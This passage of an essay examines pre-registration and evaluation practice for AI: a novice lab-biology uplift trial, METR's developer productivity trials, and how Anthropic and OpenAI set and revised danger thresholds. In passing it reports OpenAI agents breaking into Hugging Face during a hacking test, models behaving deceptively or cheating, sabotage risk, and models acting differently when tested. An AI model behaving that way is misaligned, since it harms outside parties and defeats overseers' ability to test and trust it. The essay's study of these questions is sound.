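The best-known evidence that registration matters comes from heart disease trials. Kaplan and Irvin's *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later (8%). All of the later trials were registered before publication, while none of the earlier ones were.

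Kaplan and Irvin also found that in 12 of the 25 newer trials, researchers reported a significant benefit on some outcome related to heart disease other than the main one. If researchers had been free to call that the main result, they could have claimed success in 12 to 14 of the trials (48% to 56%), close to the old rate.

But this was a before-and-after comparison, and other things besides registration changed around 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to improve on it. The institute also became much more involved in designing the trials. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out one other explanation, that newer trials more often compared drugs with other effective drugs instead of placebos, because the share using placebos hardly changed. They did not claim that registration caused the fall.

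Deaths from all causes are a partial check, because researchers can't easily redefine death. Five of the 24 older trials that reported these deaths found a significant reduction, compared with at most one of the 25 newer trials. That difference could be due to chance, or existing care may have become harder to improve on.

Other registered trials have succeeded far more often than 8% of the time. *How Can the Evidence from Global Large-scale Clinical Trials for Cardiovascular Diseases* found that, among 83 registered heart trials with published results, 55% of the industry-funded ones were positive, against 25% of the others. The comparison is rough because those figures include trials that only had to show a treatment was no worse than the alternative. Registration probably explains part of the fall that Kaplan and Irvin found, but nobody can say how much. The 12 trials with a benefit on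 some other outcome are stronger evidence than the fall, because they show how often researchers would have had a favourable result to choose if the main outcome had not been fixed beforehand.

### Novices in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the research non-profit Active Site ran a registered trial of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory biology. AI models already did better than experts on many written biology tests, but those tests don't show whether a beginner with a model can get an experiment to work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on the trial, in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI. The other 77 had the internet and the leading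 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

The participants worked on five tasks that imitate parts of the process of building a dangerous virus, using a harmless one instead. They got goals but no instructions, and had to work out the methods and materials themselves. Three tasks formed the core of the process: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The primary outcome was whether a participant completed all three. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that someone who failed any one of them would fail to build a virus.

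Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The difference was far from significant.

### What the team fixed and what it changed

The team registered the trial before participants started work, but it registered the full statistical plan later and made several changes along the way.

| When | What Hong and colleagues fixed or changed |
|---|---|
| Before the work started | The primary outcome, and a one-sided test of whether the AI group did better |
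| Second day | An easier standard on the warm-up task, so that people who failed it could move on |
| After the start, before anyone analysing the data knew who was in which group | The full statistical plan, with a different test for the primary outcome |
| After the laboratory work ended, still before the analysts knew the groups | A pass mark for producing the virus that was one-fifth of the original |
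| Afterwards | An analysis that combined all five tasks |

The statistical test was changed because the original one is unreliable when very few people succeed. The change didn't affect the conclusion, since neither test comes close to showing that the AI group did better.

The new pass mark is a bigger change, because producing the virus was part of the primary outcome. The original mark was unrealistic because the team could give participants only small amounts of one material. The team set the new mark to match what its own staff could achieve. The old mark would have tested the supply of materials as much as the participants' skill.

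This change is acceptable because the people who made it didn't know whom it would help. Two coordinators who had no part in the analysis collected the samples, and the scientists who assessed them saw only codes. The scientists could tell that few people were succeeding, but not whether those people had used AI. Hong and colleagues could therefore correct a mistake without being able to steer the result. In the imaginary chemistry test, by contrast, the developer rechecked the answer key knowing that its own model had just failed.

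### How large an effect the trial could find

The primary outcome, completing the core tasks, turned out to be much harder to achieve than the team expected. When they planned the trial, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the tasks. If so, having about 75 people in each group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting the difference.

Because only five people in the internet group succeeded, at least 13 (17%) in the AI group would have had to succeed for the difference to be significant. The trial would have had an 80% chance of finding a significant difference only if AI had raised the true success rate from 6.6% to about 22%, more than tripling it. Detecting a doubling with the same reliability would have required about 280 people in each group.

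The 95% interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's true rate was 6.6%, the rate with AI could have been anywhere from under 2% to about 17%. This is good evidence against the huge improvement the team had planned for, but it doesn't show that AI made no difference.

This matters more in a test for danger than in an ordinary drug trial. In a drug trial, the 5% level limits the chance of claiming that a drug works when it doesn't. In a biosecurity test, it limits the chance of a false alarm, but missing a real increase in what novices can do is the worse mistake. To avoid that mistake, a plan would state the largest increase the testers could accept, and count the model as safe on this measure only if the whole interval fell below it. If the limit had been a doubling, this trial would have failed to show that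 the models were safe, because its interval extends to 2.62. Hong and colleagues note that nobody agrees on how much help to novices is meaningful, although AI developers have safety policies that depend on it.

### What the other outcomes add

The rest of the results look better for AI.

| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Ratio (95% interval) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Primary |
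| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | Secondary |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 (1.02 to 1.63) | Supporting |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | Secondary |
| Producing the virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | Secondary |
| A typical task of this kind | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | Post hoc |

Without a registered primary outcome, Hong and colleagues could have made the third row their headline result. They report that among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, AI users were 28% more likely to grow the cells successfully, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). But this was one of several tasks, analysed for one of two sets of participants, and they did not correct for testing four secondary outcomes. A strict correction would require P to be below 0.0125.

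The last row comes from a statistical model that the team fitted because successes on the individual tasks were too rare to analyse well. It combines all five tasks and allows for differences in their difficulty and in the participants' skill. It gives an 86% probability that AI helps on a new task of this kind. The best estimate is that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42, but the interval around that estimate includes 1, which would mean no effect. Three other versions of the model gave broadly similar overall estimates, so the result doesn't seem to depend on which version the team chose.

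The estimate also shouldn't be multiplied across tasks, because the tasks weren't independent. If they had been, the separate success rates in the internet group would imply that about 1% of people completed all three core tasks, but 6.6% did. A few able people seem to have succeeded at everything. Multiplying a 1.42-fold improvement across three tasks would make success at all three almost three times as likely. The team's model estimated a 1.32-fold improvement for the core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

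People in the AI group also got further through the tasks. For 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the other group. These results overlap, because anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has also reached the first three, so they are weaker evidence than 21 independent results. Even so, AI may well have helped people to start and make progress without helping many more of them to finish. This finding is exploratory, but the team could test it properly by making progress through the steps the primary outcome of its next trial. That trial would need fewer people than one that measured complete successes, which are rare. The drawback is that progress through the steps doesn't show whether people can finish the work and produce a virus.

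Which outcome researchers choose can matter more than when they choose it. In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported that novices with AI did significantly better on computer-based biology tasks than novices with only the internet, and also beat experts. Both findings can be true, because planning an experiment on a screen and carrying it out by hand require different skills. Registering either outcome in advance would not show which one better predicts a real threat.

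Hong and colleagues' result also applies to the AI models of mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out during the trial, and participants got access to them partway through, so the treatment wasn't completely fixed. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

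### Predicting the result and what it would mean

While the trial was under way, Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect predictions of its results. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey of 77 biosecurity experts, virologists, and "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Virologists, who know the work best, gave the highest median forecasts, 30% and 40%. The superforecasters' medians of 8% and 16% were closest to the actual results.

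These forecasts prevent people from claiming afterwards that the result was obvious. They also suggest that Hong and colleagues' mistaken planning assumptions weren't careless, since most experts were too optimistic as well.

The survey also covered what the trial would imply about risk. Before seeing the results, the median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance of a very large disease outbreak caused by people, whether by accident or on purpose, in 2028. After seeing them, the 65 people who answered again gave a median of 0.2%. Their median estimate rose to 0.7% for a hypothetical repeat with newer models in which 25% of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the internet group did.

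Most evaluators wait until they have a result to decide what to conclude from it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to say what evidence would have changed their minds, and the survey shows one way to do this with numbers. The numbers are still only opinions, and nobody can check a forecast of 0.3% against a single outbreak that does or doesn't happen. But if a new trial finds a fivefold improvement, these forecasters will find it harder to call it unimportant.

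### METR's trials with software developers

METR, which produces the time horizons, has also tested whether AI makes programmers faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects. Random assignment decided whether they could use AI for each task. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39% longer.

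The developers' beliefs were therefore wrong by almost 40 percentage points. This is a strong reason to run randomised trials instead of asking people how much AI helps them. Becker and colleagues also examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, such as the size of the projects and the developers' experience with AI, but they did this after an unexpected result, so the explanations need to be tested separately.

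In August 2025, METR started a second trial with the same basic design. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February and said they were unreliable. Among the returning developers, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among the new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

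The main problem was that developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. AI probably saves the most time on those tasks. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 5% on eight of them and 60% on the other two. The average saving is 16%, but if the developer holds back the last two, the trial will measure 5%.

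METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. Some developers ran several AI agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they could no longer say how long one task took. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

METR is therefore redesigning the trial. Its options include running shorter and better-paid experiments, giving everyone the same tasks, and assigning each developer to use AI on all tasks or none. This last option would stop developers from choosing tasks based on whether they could use AI, but it would increase refusals and require more participants to get a clear result.

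A sceptic could say that METR lost faith in its design when the measured savings came out smaller than people expected. METR based its view that AI now helps more than it did in early 2025 partly on conversations with developers, even though its own first trial had shown how unreliable such impressions are. But METR published the full results and the data, and the evidence of missing tasks doesn't depend on how large the savings were. Missing tasks also affected the first trial to some extent. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* describes how one participant held back tasks that felt too important or daunting to do without AI. If many developers did this, the 19% slowdown partly reflects which tasks they were willing to risk having to do without AI.

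An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to correct for the missing tasks and developers. Using values deliberately chosen to favour AI, it estimated a saving of about 20%, compared with 6% in METR's overall results, and warned readers not to treat the 20% figure as a best guess. This is a sensible use of exploratory analysis because it shows how much the missing data might matter without claiming to have recovered them.

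Surveys avoid the difficulty of getting people to work without AI, but they rely on people's beliefs about its effect, which can be wrong. In METR's survey of May 2026, respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March of that year. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier gap between people's beliefs and the measured effect.

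Registration could not have kept the second trial valid, but a plan written in 2025 could have set how many refusals or withheld tasks would make the estimate unusable. That would have given METR a better answer to the sceptic.

### Registering AI evaluations

Several researchers now want AI evaluators to adopt medicine's practice of pre-registration. *Reproducibility* (2025) argues for making it compulsory in AI research, while admitting that it can cause stress and lengthen projects. Conferences and journals would have to agree, and at the time none of the main AI venues required it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) suggests that venues could start by asking authors whether they registered and, if not, why not. Reviewers would also ask how many configurations the authors had tried. This seems a better first step than a mandate, because much useful work on AI is exploratory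 and only needs to be labelled as such.

*Evaluation Cards* has a question about a plan filed before anyone builds the test, including the rules for choosing and excluding tasks. METR had no such rules when it added tasks to its time-horizon suite.

Some researchers have already tried registration on systems that keep changing. *Aegix Pulse* (2026) fixed the test data, scoring rules and stopping conditions for a content-generation system. It also limited the number of modifications and kept every failed attempt on record. Once the developers had seen the test data, they could not use it to improve the system and then present it again as an independent test.

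The usefulness of a registration depends on when it was made. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, follows good practice by listing its departures from its registered plan. But it says only that the plan was registered before the paper appeared online, which alone doesn't show that the researchers wrote the plan before looking at the data.

One objection to fixing outcomes in advance is that searching through data isn't always misleading, as Mayo points out. Police can compare a DNA sample with everyone in a database without being misled, because there is a real culprit to find and the method is reliable. In AI evaluation, a tester who reads hundreds of transcripts and finds a model cheating has learned something true, even if no plan mentioned cheating. The tester would need a registered test only to claim how often the model cheats.

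Mayo also describes a disagreement with the computer scientist Benjamin Recht, whose team rebuilt the ImageNet test. In theory, people who keep submitting models to a public leaderboard should end up with models that do well there and badly on new data. Recht says he doesn't see this happening in practice and doesn't know why. Mayo replies that a paper he co-wrote often found statistically significant gaps between public and hidden scores, though she accepts that the gaps may be small. If Recht is right, some benchmarks can be reused many times and still rank models reliably, but a developer could still mislead readers by running a model with six settings and reporting only the best result.

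The hardest problem is that AI tests are quick to repeat. Hong and colleagues could hardly have run an eight-week trial in secret and then registered it as new. A developer can run many benchmarks on an unreleased model in a day, see the scores, and then register a plan that the model is sure to pass. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* avoided this by registering its plan before the next model existed, but a developer may have that model months before anyone else. A dated plan for a developer's own tests would therefore be much more credible if an outside body withheld the test questions until the plan was registered, or ran the test itself.

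## Danger thresholds written by Anthropic and OpenAI

A registered plan specifies how a developer will judge a model, but not what the developer will do if the result is alarming. Since 2023, leading AI companies have tried to decide that in advance too, with if-then commitments. Karnofsky (2024), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, describes their general form. If a model has capability X, the company must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay the model if necessary until they are. X might be the ability to talk a beginner through making a biological weapon, and Y a filter that blocks such conversations.

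The best argument for these commitments is that a company makes them before the model exists, when promising safeguards requires no immediate sacrifice. Once it has trained the model, every month of delay costs it sales and lets competitors catch up, and the people who interpret the tests know this. People with very different expectations can also agree to the same promise. Someone who thinks that no model will ever help with weapons can sign it because they expect never to have to act on it. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) presents the approach as a way to prepare for dangers that existing models did not yet pose, without slowing development more than necessary.

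An if-then commitment fixes two of the six parts of a standard, the claim (the model has capability X) and the decision (the company applies Y). A company can make one without choosing the tasks, scoring rule or pass mark it will use to judge whether the model has X.

### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic (2023) published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, with advice from ARC Evals, which later became METR. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the levels laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed its best model, Claude 2, at ASL-2. A later model would need the stricter safeguards of ASL-3 if it had either of two capabilities.

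One threshold was a model's early ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic listed the tasks that would test this and set the pass mark at a "50% aggregate success rate". The other threshold was a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, such as an attack with a biological weapon, compared with what search engines and textbooks already allow. Anthropic was still developing tests for this threshold and warned that people disagreed about how such attacks would happen.

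Anthropic also tried to make sure that no model could become dangerous between two tests. It planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power that training would have taken without better methods. It aimed for tests that a model would trigger at a sixth of the dangerous level of effective compute. A model just below that trigger point could then grow fourfold before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 short of the dangerous level (6 ÷ 4). This works only if someone can measure how far below the dangerous level a test is triggered.

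The strongest promise was Anthropic's commitment to pause. GovAI, a research group on AI governance, describes it in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* as a commitment to stop development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The commitment did not depend on what other companies did. When Anthropic measured how much risk a model added, it left competitors' models out of the comparison, because it held that a danger in their models would not make the same danger acceptable in its own. It envisaged substantially loosening the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing ahead recklessly.

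Anthropic did not define ASL-4, because it expected any early definition to be wrong. It promised to write the ASL-4 tests before it trained an ASL-3 model.

Anthropic also wrote down how it could change a test. If a model triggered a test before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the test was too strict. If it was, Anthropic could replace the test after consulting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of its board, and getting the board's approval. The mistake was to require this check only after a test had been triggered. Nobody had to review a test that was too lenient unless the problem came to light some other way.

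### Dropping the fixed tests

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped naming tests in advance and instead required itself to make a positive case that each model was far enough below each threshold. The change log in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasons: fixed tests could miss new risks or be triggered too early, and the most accurate tests changed so often that getting board approval beforehand was impractical.

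At the same time, Anthropic weakened the only threshold with a pass mark. It decided that a model that could copy itself at the level it first had in mind would not need ASL-3 safeguards, so reaching that level would only prompt more tests. It also dropped the sixfold buffer. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not designed its tests in one area to provide the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It also admits finishing one round of tests three days late and leaving basic ways of drawing out a model's ability, such as taking the best of several attempts, out of some tests. The omission is more serious than the delay because it can make a dangerous model look safe.

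Anthropic made these changes while its models were, by its own assessment, still well below the misuse threshold. The next changes came shortly before it first used ASL-3 safeguards. On 31 March 2025 it dropped the promise to write the tests for the next level early, explaining that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups. On 14 May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to protect models from any sophisticated insider. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reports that the company announced the first model with ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May.

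Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round its filters, and that only a few employees could steal a model. That may well be right, but Anthropic adopted this argument eight days before the standard applied to a product. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accused the company of retreating as the news broke. Anthropic's log records both changes, so the charge that it backpedalled is stronger than the charge that it did so quietly.

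### Acting on what nobody could rule out

For Claude Opus 4, the relevant threshold was CBRN-3, named after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would reach it if it could "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, making or using such weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on tasks that stand in for weapons work, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not determined that the model crossed the threshold, but it applied the stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. It kept the right to remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

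Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* gives the rule behind this decision. A model needs the stricter safeguards if it reaches a threshold, or if Anthropic has not yet shown that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic had adopted this approach seven months earlier. It no longer had a fixed test, but it had decided in advance that it would have to show a model did not need the stricter safeguards, and it followed that rule when the evidence was unclear.

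Whether a company adds safeguards can depend entirely on the burden of proof. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues neither showed nor ruled out that AI doubled beginners' success rate. Given that result, a company that considers a doubling dangerous would add safeguards if its policy is to act until danger is ruled out, but not if its policy is to wait for proof of danger.

The choice also affects how carefully a developer tests. A developer that only has to act on proof of danger can run small, careless tests, find nothing and release its model. One that has to rule danger out has a reason to run better tests, because small, careless ones won't be enough to allow a release.

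Better trials can be very large, however. If 6.6% of beginners succeeded with or without AI, a trial would need roughly 460 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of the success rate. That is about six times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

Anthropic (2026) reports that it is stuck in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

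If every new model passes the quick tests, "cannot rule out" will be true of all of them and won't distinguish between them. It can still be a sensible basis for action, depending on how bad each kind of mistake would be, as with the chemistry pass mark. If missing the danger would be 100 times as bad as adding needless safeguards, the company should act once the odds of danger exceed 1 to 100, or about 1%. If needless safeguards become 50 times as bad, perhaps because they now include a long pause, it should wait until the odds are 1 to 2, or about 33%. People might say "we cannot rule it out" in either case, so a company that uses the phrase should say how large a chance it means.

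By Anthropic's account, the ASL-3 filters added only moderate computing costs. That made May 2025 a fairly easy test of the policy.

### Version 3.0 and the pledge to pause

The next levels would have been much more expensive. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. In version 3.0 (February 2026), it replaced that promise with a list of what it plans to do regardless of other companies and a more demanding list of what it thinks the whole industry should do.

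Anthropic now promises to delay a model in only two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case for it. Anthropic would then delay until its own precautions matched theirs.

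These conditions reverse the burden of proof. In May 2025, Anthropic had to add safeguards because it was unsure what a model could do. Under version 3.0, it is released from its promise to delay if it is unsure what competitors are doing. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies and will have to use its judgement.

Anthropic says it made the change partly because the ambiguous evidence had given it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. It adds that governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness, and that some of the safeguards it had imagined for later levels seemed beyond any one company. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes full protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the old promise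 on paper by defining the later levels to be easy to meet, but it argues that this would have defeated the purpose.

Its central argument is that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace of development, and the careful ones will lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. This is a serious argument, but any developer can make it by assuming that it is one of the careful ones. The argument is also in tension with Anthropic's claim that its first policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months. If Anthropic's example influenced competitors then, a pause might influence them too, although they would have to give up far more to copy it.

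Anthropic added some new checks. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report explaining whether its models have crossed any thresholds and why it thinks their benefits justify the remaining risk. If a report relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous, both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it. An outside reviewer with no financial interest in Anthropic must examine any report that covers a highly capable model and withholds a lot from the public. These checks make it harder for Anthropic to reason badly in private, but they don't specify in advance what result would stop a release.

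In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could still pause in other circumstances if it saw fit, which any company can do without a policy.

### Thresholds that moved

Anthropic has repeatedly rewritten its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

| Date | What would count |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two levels: fully automating entry-level research work, and dramatically speeding up progress |
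| February 2026 | AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| April 2026 | The same doubling, now explicitly of progress in AI capabilities and not of researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI |

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) gives an example of what doubling means. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, the combined yearly gain is a factor of 9. Doubling the rate means making two years' gains in one year, which is a factor of 81 (9 × 9) rather than 18.

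The July revision also dealt with a case that the earlier wording had left open. Suppose progress would have slowed from a factor of 9 a year to a factor of 3 without AI tools, but AI keeps it at 9. AI has then doubled the rate, because 9 is two years' progress at a factor of 3. Anthropic would still say that the threshold had not been crossed, since progress is no faster than before. It wants the threshold to mark the start of AI improving itself at an ever faster rate, and a steady trend doesn't show that. The definition is coherent, but a company could owe half its progress to AI without reaching the threshold. Anthropic says the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize".

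Anthropic's removal of the entry-level research threshold in February 2026 is harder to defend. On 10 February, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach the threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgements than it would like. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release the model under ASL-3, but thought that Anthropic's process was breaking down and was not on track to give reliable answers for Opus 5. Two weeks after the announcement, Anthropic published version 3.0, which kept only the much higher threshold.

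If Claude had crossed the old threshold by being able to do a junior researcher's job, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic kept much of that requirement, because it had already promised reports on sabotage risk for its strongest models, and version 3.0 covers sabotage separately. But it no longer had to say whether Claude had crossed the old threshold, which it had found hard to rule out.

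Anthropic's current policy has two weapons thresholds, CB-1 for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. In February, CB-2 covered AI that could "significantly help threat actors", such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, to make weapons far more destructive than Covid-19. Since 26 May it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop such weapons, which now need only be about as destructive as Covid-19. The threshold now requires more help from the AI but less harm from the weapons. A company that simply wanted to avoid crossing the threshold would have had no reason to reduce the harm required. Still, a model that gave an expert team a great deal of help without replacing a leading specialist could count under the February wording but not under the present one.

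The new wording is more exact. It describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. The specialists the team would otherwise need number in the hundreds, and the comparison is with a world that has only the AI models of 2023. Nobody can safely run an experiment that makes this comparison, so testers have to rely on substitutes, such as harmless tasks that need similar skills.

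In September 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the document that reports a new model's tests and risks) put the model at CB-1 but not CB-2, and found no sustained doubling of research speed. The CB-1 wording is close to that of CBRN-3 from 2025. Anthropic had rewritten CB-2 four months before the card, and the research threshold less than three months before. It made both changes before Opus 5.5 came out, but it probably already had a good idea of what its next model could do.

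To assess Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic relied partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5. Testers can usually rank two models more reliably than they can judge one against a threshold. But if Anthropic had been wrong about Fable 5, the comparison would have carried the mistake over to Opus 5.

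### OpenAI and Astra

The top two levels for hacking in OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, are High and Critical. In February 2026, as a precaution, the company treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a Critical model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step".

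On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, which it had not yet released. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, from a few days of internal test results and expert opinions. On 1 September, after more tests, it declared Astra Critical. *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*, a secondary account, reports that OpenAI used public and private benchmarks as well as expert assessments, and that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning security flaws into working attacks. That score doesn't show how the test compares with "many well-protected systems", so somebody still had to judge that.

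OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a definite answer on cybersecurity in 25 days, whereas Anthropic still called its biological evidence ambiguous nine months after it activated ASL-3. The difference probably has more to do with how the two risks are tested than with the companies. A tester can let a model attack a copy of real software and see the same day whether the attack works, but growing cells takes weeks, and nobody is allowed to test the final step.

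OpenAI launched Astra two days after declaring it Critical. Its rules called for stronger safeguards but didn't require it to withhold the model. OpenAI had acted on its doubts in early August, so it had more than three weeks to prepare those safeguards. The dates alone can't show whether that was enough time, or whether OpenAI delayed the declaration until it was ready to launch.

A separate incident showed that models below OpenAI's top danger level could do real damage, a gap that better hacking tests would not have closed. In July, before anyone outside OpenAI had used Astra, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, while taking a test of hacking skill. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold*, reports OpenAI's statement that Astra was not involved, and that OpenAI had rated its earlier systems High. Astra was the first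 model OpenAI rated Critical, its top level, so the attack came from models rated lower.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) cites the attack and the early evidence on Astra as reasons to strengthen monitoring and containment at every stage of training. OpenAI also set out to rewrite its safety rules, and in September it shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of the model's behavior in internal tests. The revision clearly followed from something OpenAI had learned, and it made the rules stricter. OpenAI could have learned this before the attack, though, since a company that tests a model's hacking skill can foresee that the model might attack something outside the test.

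### Revision as learning or as convenience

Outsiders often cannot tell why a company revised its policy, because an honest revision can also be convenient. They can more easily check whether anyone independent could have objected before the change took effect. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company publishes a new version no later than the day it takes effect, which can leave outsiders no time to comment. In April 2026, Anthropic strengthened this oversight by giving the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July, it weakened oversight by guaranteeing the fully unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information.

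A LessWrong post, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, suggests that companies should act as though they had written their commitments years ago. It imagines a list from 2020 that calls for a pause if AI behaves deceptively, points out that models have since done so, and concludes that companies should pause now. People's sense of what is alarming may well have drifted since 2020. But the post sets its 2020 thresholds after the models' later behavior was known, which is like choosing a trial's main outcome after seeing the data.

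Anthropic's threshold of 50% on a list of tasks is better evidence, because Anthropic did write it down in 2023. It now believes it set the threshold too low. If it had been unable to change it, it might have had to pause, or apply expensive safeguards to a model it considered harmless. Companies that expect to be in that position will make vaguer promises, or none. This is a good reason to allow revisions, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic also stopped setting pass marks in advance.

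Anthropic could make its revisions easier to judge by applying both the old and the new wording to one generation of models, much as METR ran old models on its new tasks. If Opus 5.5 fell short of CB-2 on both the February and the May wording, the rewrite made no difference to the decision. If the model had reached the old threshold but not the new one, outsiders would know the rewrite had changed the result and could ask Anthropic to defend the new wording.

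## Alignment tests on models that behave differently when tested

Most of Anthropic's and OpenAI's danger thresholds concern what a model can do. Both companies also have to judge what their models tend to do when nobody has asked for harm, such as whether an agent that gets stuck on a task will break a rule to finish it. Developers call tests for this "alignment tests". These tests usually have to support the claim that a model won't do something, and the claim has to hold in far more situations than anyone can try.

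### Four differences from thermometers

Regnault could assume that the air in his thermometers would expand the same way from one day to the next, whatever he used them for, but people who test AI models can't assume that a model will behave the same way when it isn't being tested.

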